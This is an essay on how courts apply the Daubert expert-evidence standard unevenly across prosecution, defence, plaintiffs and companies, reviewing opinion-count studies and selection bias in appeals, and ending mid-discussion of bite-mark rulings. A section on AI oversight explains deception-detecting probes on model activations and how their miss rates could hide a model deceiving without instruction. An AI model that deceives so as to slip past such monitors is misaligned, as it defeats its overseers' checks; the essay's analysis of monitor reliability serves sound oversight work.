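# Uneven application of the Daubert standard in criminal and civil cases, and its warning for AI oversight

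## The Daubert test, and interpretability evidence about AI models

Federal judges in the United States, and judges in many states, use the Daubert standard to decide whether a jury may hear an expert witness. The standard allows expert evidence only if it is relevant and reliable. It is named after the 1993 Supreme Court decision *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* and is now part of Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which applies to both civil and criminal trials.

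Legal scholars have long complained that courts scrutinise expert evidence differently in civil and criminal cases. Dwyer (2007), in *(Why) Are Civil and Criminal Expert Evidence Different?*, observed that the Daubert standard covers both but "is not equally applied". On Dwyer's account, judges are stricter with experts in civil cases than in criminal ones. Within civil cases, they are stricter with plaintiffs' experts than with those of the companies being sued, and within criminal cases, they are stricter with the defence's experts than with the prosecution's. Neufeld (2005), in *The (near) irrelevance of Daubert to criminal justice*, called the decision "almost irrelevant" to criminal cases because defence lawyers rarely invoke it against the prosecution's experts.

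If these scholars are right, a rule meant to keep bad science away from juries protects companies' money better than defendants' liberty. One would expect it to protect defendants at least as well, since a wrongful conviction usually harms a person more than a wrongful award of damages harms a company. But Dwyer cautioned that reported rulings are an uncertain guide to what happens in ordinary trials, so the size of the gap is unclear.

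A similar problem could arise wherever officials have to decide which technical evidence to trust, including in the oversight of artificial intelligence. Researchers can now examine an AI model's internal computations as well as its answers, and they use the findings to argue that the model is safe or dangerous. Whoever weighs those arguments will need some test of reliability, and could apply it unevenly.

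### From Frye to Kumho Tire

Courts screen experts because the people who decide cases usually cannot check the science themselves. Albright (2023), in *A scientist’s take on scientific evidence in the courtroom*, adds that a court has to reach a verdict using the science available at the time, whereas scientists who disagree can run another experiment.

The first major federal test for expert evidence came from a murder case. James Frye confessed to killing a Washington physician, then withdrew the confession. His lawyers recruited William Marston, a psychologist who believed he could detect lies from changes in blood pressure, but the trial court refused to hear him. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), an appeals court upheld the exclusion of this defense witness because his method had not yet "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". General acceptance remained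 the dominant test for seventy years, and Albright notes that many state courts still use it.

*Daubert* replaced it in the federal courts. Parents claimed that Bendectin, a drug against nausea in pregnancy, had caused their children's birth defects, and the trial judge shut out their expert evidence because it relied on methods that scientists did not generally accept as proof of causation. The Supreme Court held that general acceptance could no longer be the only test. Judges now had to assess reliability for themselves, a task known as gatekeeping, and the Court gave them five factors to consider. The National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter in the reference manual for federal judges, lists them:

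1. whether anyone has tested the theory or technique, or could test it;
2. whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
3. its known or potential error rate, meaning how often it gives a wrong answer;
4. whether standards exist that control how people carry it out;
5. how far the relevant scientists accept it.

No single factor is decisive, and a judge may consider others. Chief Justice Rehnquist, who dissented from this part of the decision, complained that it would require judges to become "amateur scientists". The parents won on the legal question but lost their case after it returned to the appeals court. That court excluded their experts again, this time because they had done their research for the lawsuit, had not published it and had not properly explained their methods.

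The opinion also gave both strict and lenient judges language to rely on. Daniel Capra, the law professor who has long served as reporter to the committee that drafts the evidence rules, writes in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024) that "there is language in Daubert for everyone". The Court told judges to make sure that evidence is reliable, but it also called cross-examination the right remedy for evidence that is "shaky but admissible".

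Four years later, in *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court settled how closely appeal courts should check a trial judge's rulings on expert testimony. Robert Joiner, an electrician and former smoker with lung cancer, blamed his work with fluid that contained PCBs, a family of industrial chemicals. His experts relied partly on studies of infant mice that had developed a different cancer after researchers injected them with massive doses. The trial judge found these studies too far removed from Joiner's case and excluded the testimony. The Supreme Court held that an appeal court must defer to such a ruling unless the judge abused his discretion, whether the ruling admits an expert or excludes one. It rejected Joiner's argument that appeal courts should look more closely when exclusion decides the whole case.

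The last of the three decisions, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999), extended gatekeeping to every kind of expert, including engineers and people who testify from experience. A tyre had blown out on a minivan, killing a passenger. The family's expert, Dennis Carlson, inspected the tyre by eye and by hand and blamed a defect, on the theory that misuse would have left at least two of four physical signs. The tyre was bald in places, had two badly repaired punctures and showed traces of those signs, which he dismissed as insignificant. The Court upheld his exclusion. It also gave trial judges as much latitude in choosing how to test reliability as in deciding whether an expert's testimony is reliable.

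In Carlson's method, an experienced person inspects an object and judges what caused the marks on it. Forensic comparison is similar. An examiner judges whether two fingerprints or two marks on bullets share a source. *Kumho Tire* covers both kinds of evidence, yet according to the National Academies, most courts have continued to admit forensic opinions as technical expertise under that decision.

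Together, *Joiner* and *Kumho Tire* mean that two trial judges can treat similar experts quite differently without either making an error that an appeal court would correct. Appeal courts do check, without deference, whether the judge used the right legal framework, and a judge who declines to decide at all has abused his discretion. Within those limits, trial judges have a great deal of freedom, and an uneven pattern could develop without anyone openly breaking the rule.

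### Who has to prove reliability

The Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* (2023) requires the proponent, the party offering a qualified expert, to show the court that four things are more likely than not: the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony is based on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable principles and methods, and the expert's opinion reliably applies those methods to the case. The words "more likely than not" were added only in 2023, after many courts had wrongly left some of these questions to juries.

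"More likely than not" means a probability above 50%. A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but only has to show that an expert is more likely than not reliable, which is the same standard a civil plaintiff must meet. The side offering the expert does not have to show that the expert is right. Two experts who contradict each other can both be allowed to testify if each reached their opinion by a sound method.

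The judge need not make any finding unless somebody objects, so in practice gatekeeping depends on a challenger, meaning a party that asks the judge to exclude the evidence. If nobody challenges an expert, the testimony can reach the jury untested.

In one firearms prosecution, the Sixth Circuit gave DNA evidence a full Daubert examination. Prosecutors wanted to use a result from STRmix, a program that estimates whether a person contributed to a mixed DNA sample. The result was a ratio of 49 million to 1 in favour of the defendant's DNA being on a gun. The trial judge excluded it. The appeal court went through the five factors and reversed, citing tests on laboratory-made mixtures, more than 50 peer-reviewed articles, published standards and wide use. On error, it found that the program had correctly ruled out people who had contributed no DNA 99.1% of the time. That figure describes false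 positives, where a method finds something that is not there. It does not measure false negatives, where a method misses something that is there, and a method with few false positives can still produce many false negatives.

### Four parties, and what each stands to lose

Reliability rulings fall on four kinds of party. The rule treats them alike, but exclusion does very different things to them.

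| Party | Typical expert evidence | What follows if the judge excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Civil plaintiff | A doctor or engineer who says that a product caused the harm or was defective | The case often ends before trial |
| Civil defendant | A scientist who disputes the plaintiff's account of the cause | The company loses its reply, but the plaintiff must still prove the claim |
| Prosecution | A forensic examiner, a DNA analyst, an officer who interprets coded talk | The trial can continue on other evidence, if there is enough |
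| Criminal defendant | A psychologist on eyewitness error, a rival forensic expert | The trial continues and the jury hears less of the defence |

Civil plaintiffs are the most vulnerable because of summary judgment, in which a judge decides a case without a trial when one side has no admissible evidence on a point it must prove. Someone who blames a chemical for an illness has to show that the chemical can cause the illness and that it did so in this instance, which usually requires an expert. As the National Academies describe, defendants therefore often move to exclude the expert and, at the same time, ask for summary judgment because the plaintiff would have no expert left. The trial judges in *Daubert*, *Joiner* and *Kumho Tire* all granted summary judgment to the companies.

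Prosecutors face less risk of that kind. If a judge excludes a bullet comparison, the state may still have a witness, a confession or a phone record, though a case with little other evidence may well fail.

A judge can harm a criminal defendant by excluding the defence's expert, but admitting an unreliable prosecution expert is often the more serious mistake. The Innocence Project has used DNA tests to show that several hundred people convicted of crimes such as murder and rape were innocent. In 40% of those cases, according to the keynote address *The Future of Crime Labs and Forensic Science*, prosecutors had used other kinds of forensic evidence to establish guilt. Strictness therefore doesn't always favour the same political side, because it hurts injured plaintiffs but helps the accused. Dwyer and Neufeld describe judges being strict where that helps companies and lenient where it helps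 the state.

### Probes, safety claims and risk claims

Dwyer and Neufeld wrote about courts, so the comparison with AI is an inference from their work rather than one of their findings. It can only be as strong as the resemblance between the two settings.

Interpretability evidence about an AI model comes from its internal computations and not only from its outputs. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer until it produces a reply. Researchers with access to the model can record its activations, and they often analyze them with a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a property such as deception.

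To build a probe for deception, researchers might ask a model a thousand questions, telling it to answer half truthfully and lie on the rest. They record the activations *x* at one layer for each answer and label each recording honest or deceptive. They then fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w·x + b* is high for lies and low for honest answers. The probe flags any answer that scores above a chosen threshold. Finally, they test the probe on answers not used in the fitting and count the lies it misses and the honest answers it flags.

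Suppose that this probe wrongly flags 2% of honest answers and misses 20% of lies. The developer runs it on 10,000 answers from ordinary use, and it flags 200 of them. If *d* is the number of deceptive answers among the 10,000, the expected number of flags is

0.02 × (10,000 − *d*) + 0.80 × *d*.

With *d* at zero, this comes to 200, which is exactly what the developer saw. The developer can therefore offer the reading in support of a claim that the model is acceptably safe, because the flags are no more than the false alarms that a wholly honest model would set off.

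A critic can use the same 200 flags to support a risk claim (that the model is dangerous). The critic argues that the 2% figure came from laboratory questions, and that on everyday material the probe raises false alarms only 1% of the time. At that rate, honest answers account for only about 100 of the flags. Since the probe catches four in five deceptive answers, the other 100 or so flags imply roughly 127 deceptive answers. Both sides use the same reading and method, but they disagree about one error rate and about whether a rate measured in one setting holds in another.

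The second disagreement resembles the question in *General Electric v. Joiner*, where the judge had to decide whether studies of infant mice were relevant to an electrician's cancer. A probe trained on lies that a model was instructed to tell may not recognise a model that deceives without being instructed to. If so, the true miss rate could be far above 20%, and the developer's reassurance would be much weaker. A model that told 20 lies in 10,000 answers could also easily produce 200 flags by chance.

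Whether a claim is a safety claim or a risk claim depends on its content, whoever makes it. A developer who reports a danger in its own model is making a risk claim, and an outside researcher who finds a model harmless is making a safety claim. An overseer would be applying an uneven standard if they demanded field tests before accepting the critic's 1% but took the developer's 2% on trust, and gave no reason for the difference, or if they did the reverse.

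## What counts of court rulings show and cannot show

The evidence that judges apply the Daubert standard unevenly is thinner than the number of articles about it suggests. *Is the Expert Admissibility Game Fixed?*, a study of fire and arson evidence, traces the claim to anecdotes and "a handful of empirical studies". Most of those studies count court opinions.

The best-known count is Risinger's *Navigating Expert Reliability* (2000). Risinger, a law professor, searched a legal database for every American opinion that cited *Daubert* between July 1993 and the start of August 1999, and found nearly 1,600. He read the criminal opinions himself, and a research assistant read half of the civil ones. They recorded which side had offered each disputed expert and which side won the dispute.

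Two later studies covered only criminal cases. Groscup, Penrod, Studebaker and colleagues (2002), in *The Effects of Daubert on the Admissibility of Expert Testimony*, examined 693 criminal appeals from the five and a half years on either side of *Daubert*. They recorded whether the trial judge had admitted the expert and what the appeal court decided. Garrett and Fabricant (2018), in *The Myth of the Reliability Test*, started with more than 850 state criminal opinions that mentioned Rule 702's reliability requirements. They kept the 229 that quoted their state's version of the rule and discussed reliability at least briefly.

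*Judicial Treatment of Daubert Motions* (Cooper, 2015) used a random sample of about 1,010 federal civil lawsuits from 2003 to 2014, which contained 2,127 rulings by trial judges on requests to exclude an expert.

The table shows how often the side attacking an expert won, according to who had offered that expert.

| Study and courts | Prosecution's experts | Criminal defendants' experts | Civil plaintiffs' experts | Civil defendants' experts |
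|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risinger, federal appeals | 6 of 67 | 44 of 54 | nearly two-thirds | just over half |
| Risinger, federal trial courts | 1 of 12, in part | 28 of 42 | nearly two-thirds | under half |
| Risinger, state courts | 50 of 211 | about three-quarters of 70 | 40% | about 40% |
| Groscup and colleagues, at trial | 4.2% | 92.2% | – | – |
| Groscup and colleagues, after appeal | 14.9% | 81.2% | – | – |
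| Garrett and Fabricant, state courts | 16 rulings | 34 rulings | – | – |
| Cooper, federal trial courts | – | – | 50%, at least in part | 40%, at least in part |

The contrast is most striking in federal appeals. In criminal cases, the prosecution won 61 of the 67 disputes over its experts. In civil cases, nearly 90% of disputes concerned a plaintiff's expert, and defendants won nearly two-thirds of those.

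Criminal defendants gained even less than these numbers suggest. Only one of the prosecution's six losses overturned a conviction because the evidence itself was unreliable. It concerned a portable breath tester in a vehicular homicide case. In three others, the appeal court found that the expert had testified outside his or her field but called the error harmless, meaning it had not affected the verdict. Defendants also complained 54 times that the trial judge had wrongly excluded their own expert, and they lost 44 times. Seven of their ten wins only sent the case back for a hearing on the expert, and just one brought a new trial because of the exclusion.

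In state courts, which handle the great majority of prosecutions, the gap was much narrower. Criminal defendants won 24% of their challenges to prosecution experts, against 40% for civil defendants challenging plaintiffs' experts. Risinger attributed the defence's better record partly to three kinds of evidence that state courts saw more often: DNA, an eye-movement test for drunkenness, and psychological "syndrome" evidence, especially in child abuse cases. When he added one more year of cases, the defence's wins fell to 6 of 50 and the civil defendants' rose to half, so the narrower gap may not have lasted. Many of these state courts still used older tests and cited *Daubert* only in passing.

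### How many independent counts there are

Neufeld's figures are among the most often repeated, and they look like a second count that confirms Risinger's. The National Academies reproduced them in an influential report, *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009). Neufeld wrote that federal appeal courts decided 67 defence challenges to prosecution experts in the first seven years after *Daubert*. The government lost six, and the court reversed the conviction in one of those cases. Defendants appealed 54 exclusions of their own experts and lost 44, and the courts sent seven of the other ten back for a hearing.

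All of those numbers are also in Risinger's article, but his main count covers only six years and one month. His extra year contained another 20 complaints about prosecution experts and 15 about excluded defence experts, so a fresh seven-year count by his method would have given about 87 and 69, not 67 and 54. Garrett and Fabricant also cite Neufeld for a total of 211 reported challenges to prosecution experts, the same number as in Risinger's state sample. Dwyer also gives the figures of 61 of 67 and 44 of 54.

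Neufeld and Dwyer, then, were almost certainly repeating Risinger's count, so the figures in all three, and in the National Academies' report, amount to one piece of evidence. Groscup and colleagues collected their own data, as did Garrett and Fabricant. But the periods covered by Risinger's and Groscup's studies overlap by more than five years, so some of the same federal appeals probably appear in both.

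### Why appeals exaggerate the gap

Nearly all the criminal figures come from appeals, and the cases that reach an appeal are a very unusual selection. The National Academies' 2009 report goes through the possibilities. Suppose a defendant asks the judge to exclude a prosecution expert:

- If the judge agrees and the jury acquits, the case is over.
- If the judge agrees and the jury convicts, the defendant has no reason to complain about a ruling that he won.
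- If the judge refuses and the jury acquits, the case is again over.
- If the judge refuses and the jury convicts, the defendant can appeal against the ruling.

Only the last combination normally produces an appeal about a prosecution expert. The prosecution can't appeal an acquittal, although it can sometimes appeal a ruling before trial. It did so in one of Risinger's 67 cases, a dispute over photographs too blurred for the expert to use.

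In a made-up example, a neutral judge admits 80% of experts, whichever side offers them. If prosecutors offer 1,000 experts and defendants offer 200, the judge admits 800 of the prosecution's experts and excludes 200, and admits 160 of the defence's and excludes 40.

Now suppose the jury convicts everyone and every defendant appeals. The defendants can complain about the 800 prosecution experts the judge admitted and the 40 defence experts the judge excluded, but not about the other 360 rulings, which favoured them. A researcher who reads only the appeals will therefore count 100% of the prosecution's experts and 0% of the defence's as admitted, although the judge admitted 80% of each.

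Groscup and colleagues found something close to this. In their sample, trial judges had admitted 95.8% of prosecution experts and 7.8% of defence experts. They warned that these rates describe only appealed cases. The warning is essential because a neutral judge could have produced nearly the same figures.

A heavily biased judge could also have produced these percentages. If the judge in the example had admitted 99% of the prosecution's experts and 20% of the defence's, the appeals would still show admission rates of 100% and 0%. We therefore can't infer from the percentages how trial judges treat the two sides.

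The results after appeal don't help much either. Once the appeal courts had ruled, 85.1% of the prosecution experts and 18.8% of the defence experts in Groscup's sample counted as admissible. Groscup and colleagues rightly took the change as a sign that appeal courts don't automatically uphold trial rulings. But the change was about the same size on both sides. The share of prosecution experts admitted fell by 10.7 percentage points, and the share of defence experts admitted rose by 11.

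Since *Joiner*, appeal courts have had to defer to trial judges on these questions, and many did so before. If the appeal court in the example overturns 15% of the rulings it sees, with no preference for either side, it will reverse 120 of the 800 admissions and 6 of the 40 exclusions. That leaves 85% of the prosecution's experts and 15% of the defence's admissible. The real figures are within four points of these, so even-handed deference to trial judges could explain nearly all of the gap. Appeal judges who favoured prosecutors could also have produced it.

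Deference also weakens Risinger's contrast between civil and criminal appeals. Civil appeals include both rulings that admitted experts and rulings that excluded them, because either side can appeal if it loses. Risinger found that federal trial judges rejected nearly two-thirds of the plaintiffs' experts whom defendants challenged. If a fair sample of those rulings went to appeal, and the appeal courts again overturned 15% of each kind, defendants would win about 62% of the civil appeals. At the same rate of reversal, defendants would win only 15% of the criminal appeals, because nearly every disputed prosecution expert in those appeals is one whom the trial judge admitted. Defendants actually won nearly two-thirds of the civil appeals and 9% of the criminal ones. Most of that contrast could therefore arise even if appeal judges treated civil and criminal rulings the same way.

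The mix of complaints on appeal fits less well with a neutral judge. In the made-up example, complaints about prosecution experts outnumber complaints about excluded defence experts by 20 to 1. The ratio was about 3 to 1 in Groscup's sample and close to even in Risinger's federal appeals. Ratios this far below the example's could arise if judges excluded an unusually large share of defence experts. But they could also arise because defendants rarely object to prosecution experts at trial, as Neufeld says, and those who never object usually have little to appeal about. Nobody can separate these explanations without knowing how many experts each side offered and how often the other side objected.

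The same problem affects the state study. Garrett and Fabricant found 34 rulings, out of 229, in which an appeal court upheld the exclusion of a defence expert, and only 16 in which it decided that a prosecution expert should have been excluded. Appeal courts sent three more cases back for further consideration. In several of the 16, the court called the error harmless and let the conviction stand. Garrett and Fabricant concede that, although prosecution experts may rarely be excluded, appeals cannot establish this. Their stronger evidence comes from what judges write in these opinions, which doesn't depend on comparing win rates.

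The appeal figures accurately describe what happens to convicted defendants. A defendant who loses a dispute over an expert at trial will probably lose it again on appeal, and the conviction often stands even if the appeals court agrees with the defendant about the expert.

### What trial judges did

Rulings by trial judges are better evidence, because a count of them can include both admitted and excluded experts, whoever won the case. But there are very few such rulings in criminal cases. Of the 649 federal trial court opinions in Risinger's main count, only 54 concerned expert evidence on guilt or innocence. Twelve of these dealt with challenges to prosecution experts. Judges admitted the evidence in full in 11, and in the other the judge let a handwriting examiner point out similarities between documents but not say who had written them. The remaining 42 dealt with challenges to defence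 experts, and the prosecution won 28.

With the extra year, there were 18 challenges to prosecution experts and 44 to defence experts. Judges admitted the prosecution's evidence in full 16 times, restricted it twice and never excluded it completely. They sided with the prosecution in 29 of the 44 challenges to defence experts.

Chance is a poor explanation for a difference that large, even in a small sample. If judges had been excluding one in five challenged prosecution experts, the probability of no exclusions in 18 challenges would be less than 2%.

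Missing rulings are a more serious worry. Risinger was fairly confident that a judge who excluded a prosecution expert would nearly always write some opinion, at least the first time that kind of evidence came up. The National Academies' 2009 report found no reason to believe this, because trial judges routinely rule on evidence without publishing anything, and a defence lawyer may object to an expert without mentioning *Daubert*. Risinger's own footnotes mention an oral ruling that limited the government's handwriting evidence in the Oklahoma City bombing trial, one of the most closely watched prosecutions of the decade. The count omits this ruling because no law report published it.

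If every decision to admit a prosecution expert had left a written opinion, about 35 unrecorded exclusions would raise the exclusion rate for prosecution experts to the rate for defence experts. That is not many for the whole federal system over seven years. But judges must also have admitted a great many prosecution experts without writing an opinion, and each of those rulings lowers the true exclusion rate. On balance, the trial figures suggest a real difference in outcomes, though its size is unknown.

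Some later evidence suggests that federal judges were not always so accommodating. The National Academies cite reported rulings from 2000 to 2005 in which trial judges excluded or restricted prosecution evidence on tool marks, bullet lead, roadside sobriety tests and handwriting. These are individual examples and don't show how often judges did this.

Risinger's trial figures also change the usual complaint slightly. Judges rejected roughly two-thirds of the challenged experts for civil plaintiffs, and about the same share for criminal defendants. Civil defendants' challenged experts did somewhat better, while judges hardly ever rejected those called by prosecutors. If these figures show an uneven standard, the clearest sign of it is leniency towards prosecutors.

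### Plaintiffs and companies

Much better data are available for the claim that judges are stricter with plaintiffs than with the companies they sue. Cooper counted trial rulings directly. His sample's two largest groups were motions by defendants and cases about torts (civil wrongs, including personal injury), and each had more than a thousand rulings.

Defendants made 71% of the motions. They won at least part of what they asked for in 50% of their motions and everything in 25%. For plaintiffs, the figures were 40% and 18%. The ten-point gap in at least partial success is unlikely to be due to chance in a sample this large, but it is far smaller than the gap in the criminal figures.

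Out of every 100 motions, about 36 ended with a judge excluding at least part of the evidence from a plaintiff's expert, and about 12 with a judge doing the same for a defendant's expert. Most of this three-to-one difference comes from the larger number of motions defendants filed, rather than from a difference in success rates. Defendants may have filed more because plaintiffs, who have to prove their case, call more experts. They may also have had more to gain, since excluding a plaintiff's expert can end the lawsuit.

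The gap also depended on the subject of the lawsuit. In tort cases, defendants won at least part of 52% of their motions and plaintiffs 37%. In intellectual property cases, where the plaintiff is often a company, the figures were 42% for plaintiffs and 39% for defendants. A newer study, Sundararaman and Tyler's *Admissibility of Intellectual Property Damages Experts*, covers nearly 1,300 decisions from 2015 to 2020, and found that judges excluded 24% of the challenged experts. Defendants challenged experts more often than plaintiffs did, but here also the two sides fared similarly, with exclusion rates that did not differ significantly. In the state courts Risinger studied, too, civil plaintiffs and defendants won their challenges about equally often.

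The evidence of a tilt against civil plaintiffs is fairly good for federal tort cases and weak elsewhere. Even in tort cases, it only describes outcomes, which might differ because plaintiffs' experts are worse on average or because defendants choose more carefully which experts to challenge. Cooper also left out lawsuits that settled before the judge had ruled, which could distort the comparison in either direction. A plaintiff with a hopeless expert may accept a small settlement before the ruling, and a company that expects the judge to exclude its own expert may also settle early.

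### Before and after the decision

Researchers can also compare rulings from before and after *Daubert* within each kind of case. If *Daubert* made judges stricter in civil cases but not in criminal ones, that would support the complaint without anyone having to compare engineers with fingerprint examiners.

The evidence for the civil half of this comparison is reasonably good. In RAND's *Changes in the Standards for Admitting Expert Evidence in Federal Civil Cases* (2001), Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill examined federal trial court opinions from 1980 to 1999 and found signs of stricter standards after *Daubert*. Opinions may be a poor guide to ordinary practice, and the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, has pointed out that Dixon and Gill, Groscup and Risinger all relied on published ones. But according to the Daily Journal's *Study Reveals Judges Examine Expert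 Testimony Thoroughly* (2000), the Center's own survey, using a different method, also found federal judges more likely to exclude expert testimony in civil cases than they had been nine years earlier.

The evidence on criminal cases is much weaker. Groscup and colleagues found no significant change in admission rates after *Daubert*. Trial judges had admitted 75.4% of the experts in appeals from before the decision and 72.2% in appeals from after it, counting prosecution and defense experts together. Many scholars have read this as evidence that *Daubert* made no difference to criminal trials.

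Selection is a problem here too. If the neutral judge in the earlier example became much stricter and admitted only half of each side's experts, the admission rates in appeals would still be 100% for the prosecution and 0% for the defence. Only the mix of complaints could change, with fewer about admitted prosecution experts and more about excluded defence experts, which would lower the combined admission rate. The stability of that rate is therefore some evidence that judges did not become much stricter, as long as *Daubert* did not also change which rulings defence lawyers chose to appeal. That is a large assumption, because the decision gave them new grounds for complaint.

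Risinger also counted judicial opinions on the subject, a measure that doesn't depend on who won. He compared the number citing *Daubert* with the number citing *Frye* in the six years before it. In the federal trial courts, the number rose from 12 to 65 in criminal cases and from 17 to 584 in civil cases. The earlier civil count may be too low, because *Frye* was a criminal case that civil lawyers had seldom relied on, so earlier disputes over plaintiffs' experts could easily have gone uncounted. But undercounting is unlikely to explain all of a thirty-four-fold increase. Whatever *Daubert* did to the standard judges apply, it led to far more arguments about experts in civil cases than in criminal ones.

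### Different experts, different results

Risinger raised a problem that even a complete record of trial rulings would not solve. Civil and criminal courts see different kinds of expert. Prosecutors, he wrote, might usually offer sound evidence, while criminal defendants and civil plaintiffs "usually proffer garbage". He said his totals could not rule this out, but he did not claim it was true.

The differences are considerable. In Groscup's sample, more than a third of the experts testified about police procedures, such as how drug dealers work, while clinical psychologists made up about 14%. *The Impact of Daubert on Forensic Science* (Fradella, O'Neill and Fogarty, 2004) sorted 93 federal opinions from after *Kumho Tire* by field. Engineering was the largest group, with 28 opinions, mostly about alleged product defects. Forensic identification, which includes fingerprints and handwriting,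 came next with 25.

When the prosecution and defence call different mixes of experts, their admission rates can differ even if the judge treats every field consistently. Suppose a judge admits 90% of police experts and 60% of psychologists, regardless of who calls them. If four in five prosecution experts are police officers and the rest are psychologists, and the defence's proportions are reversed, the judge will admit 84% of the prosecution's experts and 66% of the defence's.

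The judge may still be applying the standard unevenly. If the police experts' methods are no more reliable than the psychologists', the gap between 90% and 60% is itself uneven treatment, and it favours the prosecution. Win rates alone can't show whether this is so, because they don't measure the quality of the evidence. Researchers would have to examine the evidence itself, or compare rulings on the same kind of expert when different parties call one.

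## The same kind of evidence offered by different parties

Fire investigators and handwriting examiners are among the few kinds of expert who appear regularly in both criminal and civil courts. Prosecutors call fire investigators to prove arson, insurers call them to contest claims, and homeowners call them to show that a faulty heater caused the fire. Comparing rulings on the same kind of expert avoids much of the difficulty with Risinger's totals, which mix very different sciences.

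### Handwriting examiners

*The Daubert Double Standard* (MacKenzie, 2020) reports that federal judges admitted prosecutors' handwriting experts in 91% of criminal cases and refused plaintiffs' handwriting experts in 64% of civil cases. Both figures come from *A Tale of Two Dauberts* (Seaman, 2013). Seaman collected written opinions on whether handwriting examiners met the Daubert standard. She left out state courts so that every judge in the sample applied the same rule.

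Seaman found 45 opinions in criminal cases. Prosecutors had offered the examiner in 44 of them, and judges admitted the testimony, at least in part, in 40. The one defendant who offered an examiner lost the admissibility ruling. In civil cases she found only 11 opinions, and judges excluded the examiner in seven, or 64%. MacKenzie's description of that figure is slightly wrong, because the figure covers experts offered by both sides.

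Some of the admissions were only partial. In nine of the criminal cases, judges let the examiner point out similarities and differences between documents but not say who had written them. One civil judge did the same, and in another civil case an appeals court reversed an exclusion and sent the question back to the trial judge. Judges fully admitted the testimony of 31 of the 44 examiners offered by prosecutors (70%) and 2 of the 11 offered by civil parties (18%). Seaman doubts that the restriction protects defendants much, since jurors can easily guess the conclusion from a list of similarities.

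Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 40 of 44 and 4 of 11, although eleven opinions is a small sample and two came from the same lawsuit. If judges were equally likely to exclude an examiner in either kind of case, a gap that wide would appear less than once in a thousand samples.

The civil examiners may have been worse. Government laboratories train their own examiners, whereas anyone can hire a private one, and civil judges often found the examiner unqualified. That could explain part of the gap, but not all of it, because civil judges also objected that examiners' methods were untested, and the same objection applies to government examiners. In several criminal cases, the judge doubted the examiner's qualifications and still left the matter to the jury. Many of the criminal cases also involved the hardest task in the field, identifying the author of a short sample that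 the writer may have tried to disguise.

Two federal judges in New York treated handwriting evidence differently. In a civil suit in 2016, Judge Jed Rakoff assessed handwriting analysis against the Daubert factors and excluded the plaintiff's examiner. In the later prosecution of a man named Pitts, another judge admitted such evidence. The commentary *Almeciga* (2018) points out that the second judge did not look at studies of examiners' accuracy. The judge reasoned that courts commonly admit handwriting opinions and that excluding them altogether was "not the majority view in this Circuit".

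These two judges may not be typical, but a wider review found a similar difference in how much judges write. *Judicial Decision Making on the Admissibility of Forensic Document Examination Testimony* (Pickett, Alexander and colleagues, 2013) analysed twenty years of published decisions. Civil judges discussed more features of both the expert and the evidence than criminal judges did. This supports the claim that civil judges look harder at handwriting evidence, even if the examiners in civil cases are also worse.

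### Fire investigators

The evidence on fire experts is less consistent. In *Is the Expert Admissibility Game Fixed?*, the criminologist Rachel Dioso-Villa used 57 federal and state opinions on fire and arson experts to compare how judges treated those offered by prosecutors, criminal defendants, plaintiffs and civil defendants. She also accounted for the judge's political affiliation, the lawyers' experience, the expert's qualifications and the evidence rule in force.

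After these adjustments, which party offered the expert still had what she calls a "profound effect" on the ruling. As the usual complaint holds, prosecutors did better than criminal defendants, and civil defendants did better than plaintiffs. This pattern was weaker on appeal but persisted.

Dioso-Villa's adjustments address the objection that prosecutors and companies hire people with better credentials. But the adjustments can't account for how carefully an expert investigated a particular fire, since an investigator with an excellent CV may still have skipped the laboratory tests.

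The sample is also very small for the number of comparisons. If the 57 opinions were spread evenly over four parties and two levels of court, each group would have about seven. Suppose judges admitted five of seven experts for one party and two of seven for another. Even if judges treated both parties alike, a gap at least that large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. An effect that stands out in so few cases was probably large in that sample, but its true size could be quite different.

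Seaman also looked at fire experts and found no clear gap between criminal and civil cases. In federal criminal cases, judges admitted the prosecution's expert without restriction in five of six opinions. In the sixth, the judge allowed some of each side's expert testimony and excluded the rest. When Seaman added two cases in which judges had reviewed the fire evidence after a conviction, the criminal figure became six of eight, or 75%. In civil cases, judges admitted the testimony without restriction in 98 of 135, or 73%.

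These figures conflict with Dioso-Villa's less than they seem to. Five admissions out of six are compatible with a true admission rate anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%, so they can't show that criminal and civil judges are equally strict. In two of the five, the defence had not properly objected at trial, so the appeal court reviewed only for plain error.

Seaman's civil figure also combines plaintiffs' and defendants' experts, which could hide a gap between them. For example, if judges had admitted 67 of 100 plaintiffs' experts and 31 of 35 defendants' experts, the total would still be 98 of 135, even though they had admitted defendants' experts at a much higher rate.

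The West Virginia Innocence Project's *Evidence on Fire* (2018) argues for a sharper contrast, in which courts are lax with unreliable fire science in criminal cases and strict with the same science in civil ones. Seaman's count gives little support to the claim that civil courts are strict, since civil judges completely excluded fire experts in only 29 of the 135 cases.

Fire evidence may differ from handwriting because it is easier to check. Researchers can burn a furnished room and see what marks the fire leaves. Such experiments have discredited several supposed signs of arson, including some that prosecutors used against Cameron Todd Willingham, whom Texas executed in 2004 for the deaths of his three children. An investigator told Willingham's jury that melted aluminium proved somebody had used an accelerant, because an ordinary wood fire would not get hot enough. Experiments have since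 shown that accidental fires can burn just as hot.

It is much harder to disprove an examiner's opinion that a particular person wrote a particular note. Seaman suggests this difference might explain why judges treat fire experts more evenly. She also cites research by Joseph Sanders on drunk-driving prosecutions, where judges do exclude alcohol tests if they can tell a good test from a bad one. On this view, criminal judges are most lenient when nobody has given them a way to recognise an error. This is plausible, but six criminal fire cases are too few to establish it.

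### Two rulings on bite marks

Garrett and Fabricant illustrate the complaint with two 2015 rulings on bite-mark comparison, in which a dentist decides whether a suspect's teeth made a mark on a victim's skin.

The first came from a civil suit. Bennie Starks had spent twenty years in prison for a rape in Waukegan, Illinois, after two dentists told the jury that he had bitten the victim. DNA tests later ruled him out as the source of the semen, and prosecutors dropped the charges. He sued the police, the dentists and others in federal court.

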